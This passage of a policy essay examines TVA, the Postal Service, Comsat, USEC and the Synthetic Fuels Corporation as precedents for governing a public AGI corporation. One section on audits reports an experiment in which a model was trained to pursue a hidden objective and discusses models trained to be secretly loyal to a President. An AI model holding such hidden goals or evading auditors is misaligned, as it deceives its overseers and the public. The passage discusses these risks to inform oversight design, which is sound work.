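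It was unclear how far this power reached into government-owned companies. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General had no power to settle contract claims involving a government shipping corporation, though it accepted that the 1921 law, read alone, "might possibly be broad enough" to cover them. TVA's charter later required him to audit TVA at least once a year. His auditors treated TVA much like a department and questioned many of its payments. TVA's managers answered that they could not run a power business if an official in Washington could undo their decisions.

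Congress let TVA read the auditors' criticisms and file a reply before GAO issued its report. The dispute continued, and in June 1941 the House Committee on Military Affairs' *Amending the Tennessee Valley Authority Act* (1941) hearings examined GAO's authority over TVA's accounts. In November Congress settled the dispute largely in TVA's favor by barring GAO from disallowing spending that the board found necessary. But GAO kept "free and open access" to TVA's records, plants and warehouses, and the right to count its cash, according to the U.S. Code's *Annual financial statement; purchases and contracts; audit by Comptroller General* (2004).

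The 1941 change also weakened outside review of TVA's contracts. When a losing bidder protested a TVA purchase, GAO refused to hear the case, explaining in *Cam Industries, Inc* (1979) that any remedy "would be impossible" because GAO could not disallow the spending.

Until 1990, GAO had to audit government corporations at least once every three years. Now, under the U.S. Code's *Audits* section, it audits one only if it chooses to or a congressional committee asks. It can demand only the files and property it needs to check the corporation's financial statements.

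Under separate laws, GAO can also evaluate how well a federal program works. These evaluations are often more useful than an audit of the accounts, but they tend to come late. In 1995 GAO questioned whether TVA could survive in the long term with about $26 billion of debt, much of it from a nuclear program that had gone badly wrong. By then, more than a decade had passed since TVA canceled eight unfinished reactors. GAO's power to force officials to hand over records is largely untested. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of his energy task force, and a judge dismissed the case.

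### Inspectors general

An inspector general is closer to events than GAO and can investigate crimes as well as waste. The President appoints TVA's inspector general with the Senate's consent and can remove him. The main legal limit on removal is that the President must notify Congress 30 days beforehand. In 2022, according to Law & Crime, Congress also required "detailed and case-specific reasons" because Trump had dismissed inspectors general in his first term by saying only that he had lost confidence in them.

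On January 24, 2025, Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities." Eight of them sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, Judge Ana Reyes found that he had almost certainly broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could then give Congress the required 30 days' notice and fire them again. She put off the remaining questions until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. That ruling gives the inspectors general little reason for hope, though the Clearinghouse still lists their case as ongoing.

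*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse 2026) reports that by June 2026 Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general and his administration had held up money for the council that coordinates their work. In August, *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms 2026) reported that inspectors general in the cabinet departments had issued 15 percent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the fiscal year than the average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. The new inspector general at Veterans Affairs had been a senior adviser to the secretary she now investigates. Fewer reports don't prove that the remaining ones are worse, and staff cuts may explain some of the decline, but both the drop in reports and the staff cuts make it less likely that an official will hear bad news about the President's policies from inside the government.

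Career auditors may also lose protection. Trump has claimed that the Constitution lets him fire some career officials despite the civil service laws, and CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* describes an appeal over two immigration judges. In October, Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument in another case (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026), but higher courts may disagree.

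At the Postal Service, by contrast, the governors, not the President, appoint the inspector general for a seven-year term. They can remove her only for cause and only if at least seven of them agree in writing. In early September 2026 the board had four governors, too few to use that procedure lawfully. The inspector general's office has also been willing to criticize the Postal Service, finding in 2024 that its new processing center near Richmond, Virginia, had made local mail service worse. That May, after senators complained, the Postmaster General paused similar changes elsewhere.

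An AGI corporation would be better off with the Postal Service's rule, under which removing the inspector general requires the agreement of seven governors. A President could still get around the rule by replacing most of the board, but finding seven cooperative directors would take longer than firing the inspector general by email. The rule would also make a bad inspector general very hard to remove.

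### Regulators

TVA has no outside rate regulator. A private utility usually has to justify its rates to a state commission, where commission staff and consumer advocates can question its witnesses. Courts have generally refused to second-guess TVA's rates because its charter leaves them to the board. TVA also regulates the rates charged by the local power companies it supplies.

Other agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), regulate TVA's plants, but one federal body has trouble punishing another. In 1999 EPA accused TVA of rebuilding old coal units without the pollution controls the law required. In 2003 the appeals court in Atlanta ruled that TVA could ignore EPA's order without penalty. They settled only in 2011, when TVA agreed to close 18 coal units and spend billions of dollars on pollution controls. An AI regulator that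 found a dangerous practice at a public AGI corporation could face the same problem, and the White House could have to decide which of its own agencies was right.

TVA's worst environmental failure shows how regulators can miss a problem that staff already know about. On December 22, 2008, a dike failed at its Kingston coal plant in Tennessee and released about 5.4 million cubic yards of wet coal ash. The ash covered some 300 acres and damaged nearby homes. The dike had leaked in 2003 and 2006, and TVA staff had raised concerns about it long before that. Tennessee inspected the site, but EPA had no national rules for coal ash and did not issue any until 2014. Seven months after the spill, TVA's inspector general found that managers had ignored warnings that might have prevented it, and had then emphasized facts that would protect TVA from liability.

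The Postal Regulatory Commission has more power over the Postal Service than anyone has over TVA's rates. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. It enforces the price cap on letters, can order the Postal Service to withdraw unlawful rates, and can fine it for deliberate violations. But it can only advise on some of the decisions that matter most to the public. The Postal Service must ask for the Commission's opinion before changing service across the country, but can ignore that opinion. In January 2025 the Commission criticized a plan to collect mail less often from post offices far from the main processing centers, which would slow rural mail. The Postal Service began carrying out the plan that April. When customers appeal the closing of a post office, the Commission can send the decision back for reconsideration but can't forbid the closing outright.

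This division is probably wrong for AI. An AGI corporation's most dangerous decisions would be about service, such as which model to release and who may use it. A regulator with firm power over prices but only an advisory role on releases would control the less important decisions.

Comsat's regulator had broad powers but worked slowly. The 1962 law put Comsat's rates under the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also had to approve any borrowing and any share sale after the first. The FCC opened an investigation of the rates in 1965, the year Comsat's first satellite went into service. It had to work out how much capital Comsat was using and what return investors deserved for the risk, in an industry with no history for comparison. It did not decide until December 1975, when it ordered large cuts. Comsat appealed, a federal court mostly upheld the FCC in 1977, and the two sides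 settled the next year.

By the time of the decision, Comsat was four satellite generations past Early Bird. A regulator that took ten years to judge an AI model would be studying one that nobody used any more. Delay mattered less for Comsat because its customers could get refunds, while an AI release that goes badly wrong may do harm that a refund can't repair.

### Investors and information requests

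In 2004 Congress required TVA to file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as large private companies do, beginning with fiscal 2006. Each year TVA now publishes its debts, its major risks, the lawsuits against it and the pay of its top executives. The Postal Service files similar reports with the Postal Regulatory Commission. This check costs little and gives reporters and members of Congress reliable numbers. But securities law exists to protect investors, who mostly want to know whether TVA will repay them. The Kingston dike still failed two years after TVA began filing.

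TVA and the Postal Service are also subject to the Freedom of Information Act, but the Postal Service may withhold commercial information that a well-run business would not disclose. The Act did not cover Comsat because it was not an agency. An AGI corporation would certainly have trade secrets and probably classified records, and the Act exempts both. Requesters might still get contracts, staffing figures and board minutes. These would be useful but would reveal little about the models.

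### Lawsuits

Two unanimous Supreme Court decisions show how much a charter's wording affects who can sue.

Flamingo Industries made mail sacks for the Postal Service until it lost the contract. It then sued, accusing the Postal Service of trying to create a monopoly in mail sacks. The Postal Service's charter lets it "sue and be sued," which removes its general immunity from lawsuits. But in 2004 the Supreme Court explained that this only allows a court to hear the case, and that the law in dispute must also apply to the defendant. Antitrust law applies to a "person," and the federal government is not one. Flamingo lost because the Postal Service, as an independent establishment, was part of the government.

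The Supreme Court noted that Congress had considered making the Postal Service a government corporation and decided against it. If it had been one, the Court would have had to ask whether antitrust law's definition of "person," which includes corporations, covered it. In 2006 Congress made most of the Postal Service's competitive business subject to antitrust law, but an AGI corporation would raise the question again. A public developer with cheap federal loans could sell its models below cost until private labs failed, and without a clear clause on antitrust in the charter, those labs would not know whether they could sue.

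In the second case, the Supreme Court's *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), TVA workers were raising a power line that had fallen into the Tennessee River when Gary Thacker drove his boat into the area at high speed. The collision with the line badly injured him and killed his passenger. He sued for negligence, but the lower courts dismissed the case because TVA's workers had been using their judgment, and the government is generally immune from suits over "discretionary functions."

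That immunity comes from an exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act, the 1946 law that lets people sue the government for negligence. Congress left TVA out of the act, so the exception did not apply to it. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that TVA is as liable as a private company when it acts in the market like one. When it does governmental work that private parties don't normally do, it may be immune, but only if it is "clearly shown" that the lawsuit would gravely interfere with that work.

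The difference between these rules is very large for AI because how long to test a model, which safeguards to add and when to release it are matters of judgment. If an ordinary agency sold a model that gave a customer dangerous medical advice, the agency could defend most of those choices as discretionary. An AGI corporation with TVA's clause would have to defend them on their merits, as a private lab would.

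In 2012 a federal judge held TVA liable for the Kingston spill because its staff had not followed mandatory procedures, but under the older rule he treated many of its decisions about the dike as discretionary and therefore immune. TVA settled with property owners for $27.8 million in 2014. After *Thacker*, TVA would find it harder to claim immunity for those decisions, at least where they were part of its power business.

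Even so, many cases would be hard to classify. The legal scholar Richard Pierce, in *Is Transmission of Electricity a “Governmental Function”?* (2019), objected that the Court treated the line between governmental and commercial activity as easy to draw when it isn't. An AGI corporation would do many things near that line. Selling a chatbot to the public looks commercial, and hacking a foreign network is clearly governmental. Running the same model for the tax authorities, or testing whether it can build weapons, could be either. If the corporation did secret and public work with a single model, its lawyers would have good reason to describe as much of that work as possible as governmental.

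### When the product is a secret model

Most of these checks depend on outsiders knowing what the corporation does. The FCC could examine Comsat's rates because Comsat published them and its customers complained. Bondholders need public accounts, rivals need to see the corporation's prices to bring antitrust suits, and victims need to know what hurt them to sue for negligence. If the government claims that evidence is a state secret, a judge may exclude it and sometimes has to dismiss the whole case. Classifying the project would therefore end nearly all securities disclosure and rate regulation, and most lawsuits and information requests.

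Inspectors general, GAO and congressional committees can all work with classified records, but they lose some independence when they do. The Secretary of Defense can stop his inspector general's audit to protect national security, though he must tell Congress. GAO can't sue for records about activities the President has designated as foreign intelligence. The best precedent is probably Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep "fully and currently informed" of its work. From 1946 to 1977 the committee's members knew a great deal about the country's most secret technology, but they also became its strongest supporters in Congress.

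Secrecy would hinder a financial audit less than the other checks, because accountants with security clearances already audit classified programs. But the audit would miss almost everything people fear about AGI. Auditors look for errors big enough to mislead a reader of the accounts, often using a threshold of about 0.5 to 1 percent of revenue. For a corporation with $70 billion in revenue, that is $350 million to $700 million. Retraining a finished model to behave differently in some narrow way can cost a few thousand dollars, far below that threshold.

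Large training runs would appear in the corporation's accounts only as electricity, chip costs or cloud bills. The accounts would not show what data the staff used or what the model had learned to do. But auditors could compare the chip-hours the corporation paid for with its log of training runs, as they compare cash records with bank statements, and ask about any large gap. TVA's charter already lets GAO enter its plants and count its cash, and the equivalent here would be entering a data center and counting the chips. These checks would probably catch a large hidden training run, but not a small one or a large one that the staff had logged under a false description.

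Hidden instructions are harder to find. Some are text that the developer gives a model before each conversation, which an auditor can read if the corporation hands it over. Others are goals that training has built into the weights, which leave no text to read. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published an experiment in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and failed. This is encouraging evidence that audits can work, although the teams had reason to be suspicious and the researchers weren't trying as hard as they could to defeat them. It is much stronger evidence that auditors without access to the weights should not certify anything about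 hidden goals.

The third gap is that the accounts show paying customers but not everyone who uses the model. They would miss an official using it inside the corporation, or a White House aide with a borrowed account. Only access logs would show this use, and they would be of little use if managers could edit them. These logs matter more than the balance sheet to anyone worried about a President using AGI against his opponents.

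In January 2026 a group led by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, proposed that outside auditors get secure access to non-public information about the leading AI companies' models and practices. The group set out four levels of assurance, from limited reviews that are possible now to checks that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. An AGI corporation working for the security services would need the top level, which nobody yet knows how to provide.

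AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what outsiders may see. In 2025, for example, Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to review its assessment of the risk that one of its models would commit sabotage. METR broadly agreed with the conclusion but criticized some of the reasoning. The outside audits in the White House accord are also voluntary.

A public corporation has an advantage over a private lab in auditing, because Congress could write the auditors' access into its charter and make that access a condition of spending money. Deciding whom the auditors would report to is harder. The audit law requires reports on a corporation's accounts to go to its head and two congressional committees, which works well enough for accounts. But if auditors found that someone had trained a model to be secretly loyal to the President, they would need to be able to take that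 finding, including the classified parts, straight to Congress without permission from the corporation or the White House.

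## Corporations that changed purpose, were sold or were closed

Mission drift is a lasting move away from the purposes written in a corporation's charter. A corporation can drift into work Congress never planned and still pass every audit. Temporary departures and new ways of pursuing an old purpose don't count as drift. TVA stayed within its purpose when it added coal plants to its dams, but it drifted as electricity displaced its other work.

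Government corporations drift from their original purpose for three main reasons, which can overlap. A corporation that depends on customers for its income tends to do what they will pay for, and this was the main cause at Comsat. The companies or local groups a corporation works with can also gain influence over its decisions, which is mainly what happened in TVA's early years. Finally, Congress can rewrite the charter or order a sale, and it decided the fate of the United States Enrichment Corporation, which made fuel for nuclear power plants.

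### Comsat's search for new business

Comsat quickly did what Congress asked. It managed the satellites owned by Intelsat, an international organization, and by 1969 they covered every continent. But the other member countries wanted more control. According to Forethought, new agreements that took effect in 1973 moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself, in a transition that lasted until 1979. Comsat remained the American member and sold satellite capacity to US telephone companies, but the FCC had ordered it to cut its rates.

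That left Comsat with money, good engineers and shareholders who expected growth, but little room to expand its main business. In the 1970s it joined IBM and the insurer Aetna in a satellite network for large companies. In the early 1980s it spent heavily on a plan to beam subscription television directly to homes, then gave up in 1984 before it had any subscribers. It went on to sell films to hotel rooms, and in 1989 it bought a stake in the Denver Nuggets basketball team. In 1995 it bought the Quebec Nordiques hockey team and moved it to Denver, where it became the Colorado Avalanche. Congress had founded Comsat partly to beat the Soviet Union in space, but by then it also owned two sports teams and a film producer. In 1997 it spun off its entertainment businesses to its shareholders as a separate company.

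Comsat's charter did little to prevent this. It described one business and gave Comsat the ordinary powers of a business corporation to carry it out, but did not expressly forbid other businesses. It also let the Attorney General ask a federal court to stop Comsat from acting against the law's declared purposes. No Attorney General seems to have used that power over hotel films or basketball, which is unsurprising because the sports teams hurt nobody except perhaps the shareholders. But a purpose clause that only the Attorney General can enforce would be weak protection at an AGI corporation, because the Attorney General works for the President, who might favor the project.

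The 1962 law also limited who could own Comsat's shares. When the defense company Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Comsat in 1998, it therefore needed Congress to act before it could own the whole company. It could buy just under half in 1999. In March 2000 Congress amended the 1962 law, this time "to promote competition and privatization in satellite communications" (U.S. Congress, *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act*, 2000). The Senate committee that reported the bill called Comsat's old ownership and governance rules "unnecessarily intrusive."

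Lockheed completed the $2 billion purchase that August, after what The Washington Times (2000) called a two-year ordeal. The head of its telecommunications unit said that Lockheed would judge each Comsat business by whether it earned the "right returns," Via Satellite (2000) reported. Few apparently did, since Lockheed announced sixteen months later that it was leaving the business. Intelsat took over Comsat's main satellite operations and Viasat got its laboratories, according to COMARA's *The World Since COMSAT* (2020). A note in the U.S. Code (2011) shows that the 1962 declaration of purpose remained in force until April 2005, more than four years after Lockheed bought the company.

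### TVA and its local partners

TVA had a much wider purpose than Comsat. Besides managing the river, it had to restore worn-out land and develop the valley's farms and industry. A 1935 amendment required it to run its dams mainly for navigation and flood control, and let it generate power as far as those uses allowed.

TVA's first three directors disagreed about its priorities. Arthur Morgan wanted a planned region, with model towns and careful use of the soil, while David Lilienthal wanted cheap public power. Their quarrel endangered the whole project, according to Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA*. Lilienthal won when Roosevelt fired Morgan in 1938, and Lilienthal became chairman in 1941. He later wrote a popular book about TVA's achievements. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* discusses the book and credits TVA in his time with building a dozen dams and bringing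 electricity to seven states.

The third director, Harcourt Morgan (no relation), ran the farm program. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied it in the early 1940s and published his findings in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). TVA's leaders said they worked through local institutions instead of imposing plans from Washington. In farming, these were mainly the state agricultural colleges and their county advisers, who had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. The charter encouraged this arrangement by authorizing TVA to promote new fertilizers in cooperation with farmers' associations and experiment stations.

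Selznick called this process co-optation, in which an organization brings outsiders into its leadership to head off threats to its survival. He distinguished between sharing responsibility and sharing power, and ordinary residents on local committees got mostly responsibility. A Loyola University Chicago page quotes him describing this as a sharing of the burdens of power "rather than power itself," and adds that the families TVA moved to make way for Norris Dam knew very well where the power lay. The colleges and the Farm Bureau had no formal control over TVA, but its farm program adopted their views. Selznick found that TVA then opposed other New Deal agencies trying to help poorer farmers, left the black agricultural colleges out of its program, and dropped a policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

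In return, TVA got the support of local farm leaders, which helped it survive attacks by private utilities in court and in Congress. An AGI corporation would have the same reason to make concessions, likely to the cloud companies, chipmakers and defense contractors it would depend on. Its charter might also require an advisory committee of outside experts or members of the public. Selznick's work suggests asking whether such a committee could block the corporation's decisions, because if it couldn't, it would mainly share the blame for them.

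Later scholars have disputed or extended Selznick's account. In *Power Plays*, Richard Colignon reexamines the same early history and puts much more weight on New Deal conflicts and "ruthless domination" than on an organization adapting to its surroundings. In *Prisoners of Myth*, the political scientist Erwin Hargrove follows TVA's leaders from 1933 to 1990 and describes a decline that began around 1970, when TVA was planning the reactors that left it heavily in debt. In his account, the danger came from inside TVA, because its leaders kept acting on a story of past success after it had stopped fitting the facts.

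Selznick's evidence is mostly about farming, so it doesn't explain why TVA became a power company. A better explanation is that customers paid for electricity every month but not for flood control or healthier soil. TVA's bonds could pay only for the power system, so the other programs still depended on appropriations, which Congress stopped providing around 2000. TVA still manages the river and the land around it, but it now pays for that work almost entirely from electricity revenue. Meanwhile, its need for cheap coal had made it one of the country's biggest buyers of strip-mined coal, although its founding law required it to look after damaged land.

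The charter had no rule for dividing money among competing purposes, so the purpose with customers took priority. An AGI corporation with a mandate to do safety research, help science and sell access to its models would probably develop the same imbalance unless its charter reserved money for work without customers.

### The sale of the enrichment corporation

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, from less than 1 percent in natural uranium to between 3 and 5 percent for power plants, or to over 90 percent for weapons. The government built the American enrichment industry to make nuclear weapons, and in 1992 Congress moved its commercial side from the Department of Energy to a wholly owned corporation, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC). USEC leased two plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and near Portsmouth in Ohio. USEC is the closest precedent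 for an AGI corporation, because it sold a strategic technology to ordinary customers while the government relied on it for national security.

USEC's security job was to carry out a February 1993 agreement in which the United States would buy 500 tonnes of weapons uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years, for about $12 billion. Russia would dilute the uranium into reactor fuel, and USEC would buy the fuel and resell it to power companies. The deal would remove enough material for more than 20,000 nuclear weapons and pay the Russian nuclear workers who Washington most feared might sell their skills elsewhere.

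But the deal was bad for USEC's business. Enriching uranium cost USEC about $60 per unit of work, helped by government subsidies, while the price agreed with Russia was $82. Falkenrath (1996), in *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation*, calculated that each Russian unit that replaced one of USEC's own cut its profit by roughly $22. The money also went to a competitor, because the Russian ministry sold enrichment too. USEC bought nothing in 1994 and about half of what it should have bought over the first three years.

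All this happened while the government owned every share. Falkenrath did not blame the managers, who were acting as any business would. He pointed out that Congress had created USEC to sell it, so they were already looking after their "present and future shareholders." Until late 1995, by his account, USEC in effect set American policy on the deal because no senior security official was supervising it closely. He wanted the government to keep the corporation and order it to accept lower profits.

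In 1995 GAO estimated that USEC was worth $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion to the government if it kept the corporation, but that a sale would return only $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion. Much of the difference arose because the government borrows at lower interest rates than companies do and so values future income more highly.

Congress passed a law in 1996 to privatize the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC). The U.S. Code's *United States Enrichment Corporation Privatization* subchapter defines privatization as the transfer of all ownership to private investors, so the government would keep no shares or votes. The government completed the sale in July 1998 and received about $1.9 billion. GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* summary puts this at $800 million more than expected, partly because Congress had put the Treasury in charge of a process that USEC's own managers had been leading. The government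 probably got a good price, since the shares had lost more than 60 percent of their value by October 2000.

But the public lost control of USEC, and trouble began almost at once. To make the company more attractive to investors, the Energy Department had given it about 73 million pounds of natural uranium. Selling that stock would push down prices just as Russia was trying to sell its own uranium under the weapons deal. Thomas Neff, the physicist who first proposed the deal, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* that he warned security officials in May 1998, but Treasury and White House officials who wanted the sale blocked any action. Senator Pete Domenici, one of the privatization law's authors, asked the White House to reconsider and got no answer. Five weeks after the sale, President Boris Yeltsin told President Clinton he would end the agreement.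 Clinton talked him out of it, and Congress provided $325 million to buy some of the Russian uranium. Neff was a committed critic of the sale and an interested party, but the sequence of events supports his account.

In 1999 USEC considered quitting its role in the Russian fuel deal unless the government paid it $200 million. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) explains that USEC was not losing money on the fuel but was making less than it had expected. The Energy Secretary replied that USEC might not need any money, and it stayed on without the payment. A committee of federal agencies should have had a plan for replacing USEC but did not, and it kept no minutes of its meetings.

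The conditions attached to the sale also failed quickly. USEC had agreed to keep both plants open until January 2005 unless certain events occurred, such as its credit rating falling below investment grade. The rating fell in February 2000, and in June USEC announced that it would close the Portsmouth plant. The promise therefore lapsed when the company got into financial trouble, which is when the government needed it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar problem. The law barred it from certifying USEC if doing so would endanger a reliable domestic supply, but USEC itself provided that supply, so the commission decided that refusing would do more harm.

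Less than a year after the sale, USEC also abandoned laser enrichment, a new technology that the Energy Department had spent more than $1.7 billion developing. The department also handed over to USEC its centrifuge designs, which had cost a reported $3 billion. USEC got a license for a commercial centrifuge plant in 2007 but never built it, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *American Centrifuge Project shuts down* (2016). It stopped enriching uranium at Paducah in 2013. In March 2014 it filed for bankruptcy because of $530 million in debt, WKMS reported. It emerged that year as Centrus Energy, which did "not have a functioning enrichment plant of its own" (World Nuclear News' *Centrus files first results*).

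The government is now paying to rebuild the industry. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $2.7 billion for uranium enrichment. In July, Centrus signed a contract for its $900 million share to expand its plant at Piketon, Ohio (Nuclear News' *DOE contract boosts Centrus’s HALEU goals as Urenco continues LEU expansion* (2026)). The plant is on the same site as the one USEC closed.

USEC's defenders are right that the Russian deal worked. American officials told GAO in 2000 that USEC had performed satisfactorily, paying on time and taking the shipments. Russia delivered the last of the 500 tonnes in December 2013, on schedule. A private company carried out a security mission that hurt its profits, but only after the government had paid to rescue the deal and Presidents had intervened. American enrichment declined partly because USEC inherited plants with nearly 50-year-old technology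 and world demand was weak. A public corporation would have faced the same market, but the government could have ordered it to keep the laser program or a plant going.

### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, after the Iranian Revolution had driven up oil prices, to help companies turn coal and shale into fuel. It offered loans and price guarantees instead of building plants itself. The plan was to spend up to $88 billion and produce 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. No one had built a full-size commercial plant of the kind planned, and each one would cost around $4 billion. The corporation is a useful comparison for an AGI project started to compete with China because it was a crash program with a deadline.

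The President appointed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's seven directors with the Senate's consent. In 1984, after a year of resignations and allegations of mismanagement, the corporation's president left and the board had too few members to act legally. The corporation had financed two projects in four years. In the House, 188 members signed on to a bill to stop it from spending any more until Congress decided its purpose. The bill's sponsor, Howard Wolpe, called the corporation a "fiscal Frankenstein" beyond the control of either branch (Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement*).

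The corporation had also lost its purpose. Oil prices began to fall in 1982, and companies pulled out of their synthetic fuel ventures. The Reagan administration had already said it would not ask for money beyond the $14.9 billion then available (Congressional Research Service, 1983). In April 1985, the Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (1985) called it "an agency without a mission."

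The law that created the U.S. Synthetic Fuels Corporation provided that the program would end "in no event prior to September 1992," but Congress closed it in April 1986. One Congress can't bind the next, so even if an AGI project's charter guaranteed it a minimum lifetime, Congress could close it early by passing a new law.

The House voted in late July 1985 to cut off the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's money, but the corporation went on signing contracts through the autumn. Its spokeswoman said, correctly, that it was acting under the legal authority it had at the time. House members accused it of "blatant disregard of the public interest," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Votes to Cut Off $7 Billion Out of Fear of Spending Binge*. In December, House and Senate negotiators agreed to take back about $7 billion and put the board under tight restrictions for its last 60 days. An AGI corporation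 facing closure could do far more in five months, such as finishing a training run or licensing its models to a friendly company. Its charter would need to freeze such decisions from the first vote to close it.

Hans Landsberg, an energy economist, thought that closing the Synthetic Fuels Corporation might be unwise. In *The Death of Synfuels*, published in Resources, he argued that Congress's real mistake was setting output targets in 1980 instead of trying to learn how the technology worked and what it cost. He also faulted managers who thought of themselves as investment bankers. An AGI charter that set a deadline for reaching some level of capability would repeat Congress's mistake with higher stakes, because staff would have a reason to skip tests to meet it.

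### Drift or a new decision by Congress?

Not all of these changes were drift. Congress wrote Comsat's purpose when no private company could have built a world satellite system alone. By the 1980s private companies could compete, and in 1984 President Reagan decided that more competition was in the national interest. GAO told Congress in 2005 that the new companies had then complained that Intelsat's intergovernmental status gave it unfair advantages. On this view, Comsat had finished its job, and Congress was sensible to pass the 2000 law. Congress had planned USEC's sale from the beginning. Closing the Synthetic Fuels Corporation when oil was cheap was defensible, though Congress did it clumsily.

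The cases differ in whether Congress or the corporation moved first. Comsat's managers invested in basketball, which no member of Congress had voted for, eleven years before Congress changed the company's purposes. TVA's directors made electric power their priority in the 1930s and 1940s, and Congress later accepted that priority when it designed the bonds around it. Both cases look like drift, whereas Congress moved first with USEC and synthetic fuels.

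Members of Congress may vote for a sale without knowing what they are approving. When Congress authorized the USEC sale in 1996, it set conditions meant to protect the domestic uranium industry. It did not foresee how much uranium officials would transfer to the company, and even Senator Domenici learned too late. An AGI corporation would be harder to understand than a uranium company, so members would depend heavily on its managers to explain the effects of a sale, and those managers might expect to get rich from it. *The Nation*'s *Insider Enrichment* alleged in 1999 that insider dealing in the USEC sale had brought company officials and advisers millions of dollars in benefits, and a House committee held hearings on whether the sale had followed the law.

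### Pressure to sell a rich AGI corporation

If an AGI corporation earned large sums, someone would soon propose selling it. If it had OpenAI's reported $70 billion in yearly revenue and investors valued it at five times that, a sale would raise $350 billion, more than 180 times what the Treasury got for USEC. By GAO's method, the corporation might well be worth more to the government than to any buyer, but a Congress facing a large deficit would find it hard to turn down the money.

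The staff would want a sale too, because a stock offering would be the obvious way to match private labs' pay. Private labs might support a sale to end competition from a company with government credit, or because they hoped to buy the company themselves.

Security concerns may not prevent the sale of a government corporation. Officials who wanted to sell USEC prevailed in 1998, despite warnings that the sale could endanger a deal involving material for thousands of warheads. A law that scheduled a future sale could also do damage early, since USEC's managers began working for future shareholders several years before the company was sold.

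TVA has been better protected from sale. Presidents of both parties have suggested selling all or part of it, including Barack Obama in 2013 and Donald Trump in 2018, and the region's members of Congress, mostly conservative Republicans by then, blocked the idea each time. Customers with low electricity bills are a powerful lobby. *TVA Liberals*, by Caughey and Chatfield, studies how TVA also shaped the politics of its region, starting with John Sparkman, a congressman from northern Alabama. An AGI corporation that offered cheap access in every state would have far more supporters. That might prevent a sale, but it would also make the corporation hard to restrain if its models proved dangerous.

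Comsat drifted from its original purpose partly because its main business had stopped growing, and USEC failed in a market with too many suppliers. A successful AGI corporation would instead have more money than it could use, and these cases provide little evidence about such an organization. The closest case is USEC just before its sale, when it had about $1.2 billion in Treasury accounts. The government kept the cash and sold the company.

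An AGI corporation could also change faster than USEC or TVA did. USEC was sold six years after its founding law, and TVA's turn toward power took decades. AI systems change so fast that an AGI corporation could drift far from its original purpose in a year, through choices about customers and releases that never reach Congress. A sale would be slower, which would give opponents time to organize.

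The assets also differ. USEC sold fuel and leased its plants, so its investors never owned the dangerous material in the weapons stockpile, and the Energy Department got the Paducah plant back when USEC had finished with it. Buyers of an AGI corporation would normally get the model weights. The government could keep the technology by keeping a copy of the weights, but it would lose the power to decide who else could use it. If a later Congress bought the corporation back, it could not be sure that the former owners had kept no copies.

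## A government corporation compared with the other ways to run the project

Instead of chartering a government corporation, Congress could give an AGI project to a department, hire a contractor to run a laboratory, take a stake in private companies, or share ownership with other countries. These arrangements differ in how quickly they can raise and spend money, whom they can hire, how much the President and Congress can direct them, how well they keep secrets, and who gains from the product. Each has supporters, but few of those supporters discuss a government corporation.

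### A department or the military

The Army took over the Manhattan Project in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, so a department can move fast. Secrecy gave the project's managers a lot of freedom. In Congress, only a handful of leaders knew it existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died, as Bostrom points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Despite the secrecy, the Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos and knew more about the project than most of Congress did.

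Apollo was public, and Congress controlled it through NASA's yearly budget. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy proposed it, but NASA's budget had already been falling for three years. In 1970 NASA canceled the last three planned landings. An AGI project that depended on yearly appropriations could lose its funding just as easily, whether Congress was worried about safety or the deficit.

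The Manhattan Project and Apollo both relied mainly on contractors rather than federal employees. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and NASA spent most of its Apollo money on contractors. A department can therefore avoid federal pay limits by hiring companies, but the companies may come to understand the technology better than the officials who supervise them.

A department makes most sense if AGI is mainly a weapon. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) describes AI that way and argues that oligarchs should not control it. Presidents already command nuclear weapons directly, and those weapons are not expected to earn money from customers. But a department starting an AGI project today would have to catch up with private companies, whereas no company was close to having a bomb when the Army started building one.

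### A contractor-run laboratory

The Energy Department owns seventeen National Laboratories, and contractors run sixteen of them. The department pays each contractor's costs plus a fee. The staff work for the contractor, so the civil service rules on hiring and pay don't cover them. The government can also change the operator without closing the laboratory. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 until 2006, when a consortium that included the university took over after years of security and management problems.

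The government still limits pay by capping how much of any contractor employee's pay it will reimburse. When the current law took effect in 2014, the cap was $487,000, close to the ceiling Trump proposed for TVA. The cap has risen with wages since, and agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers.

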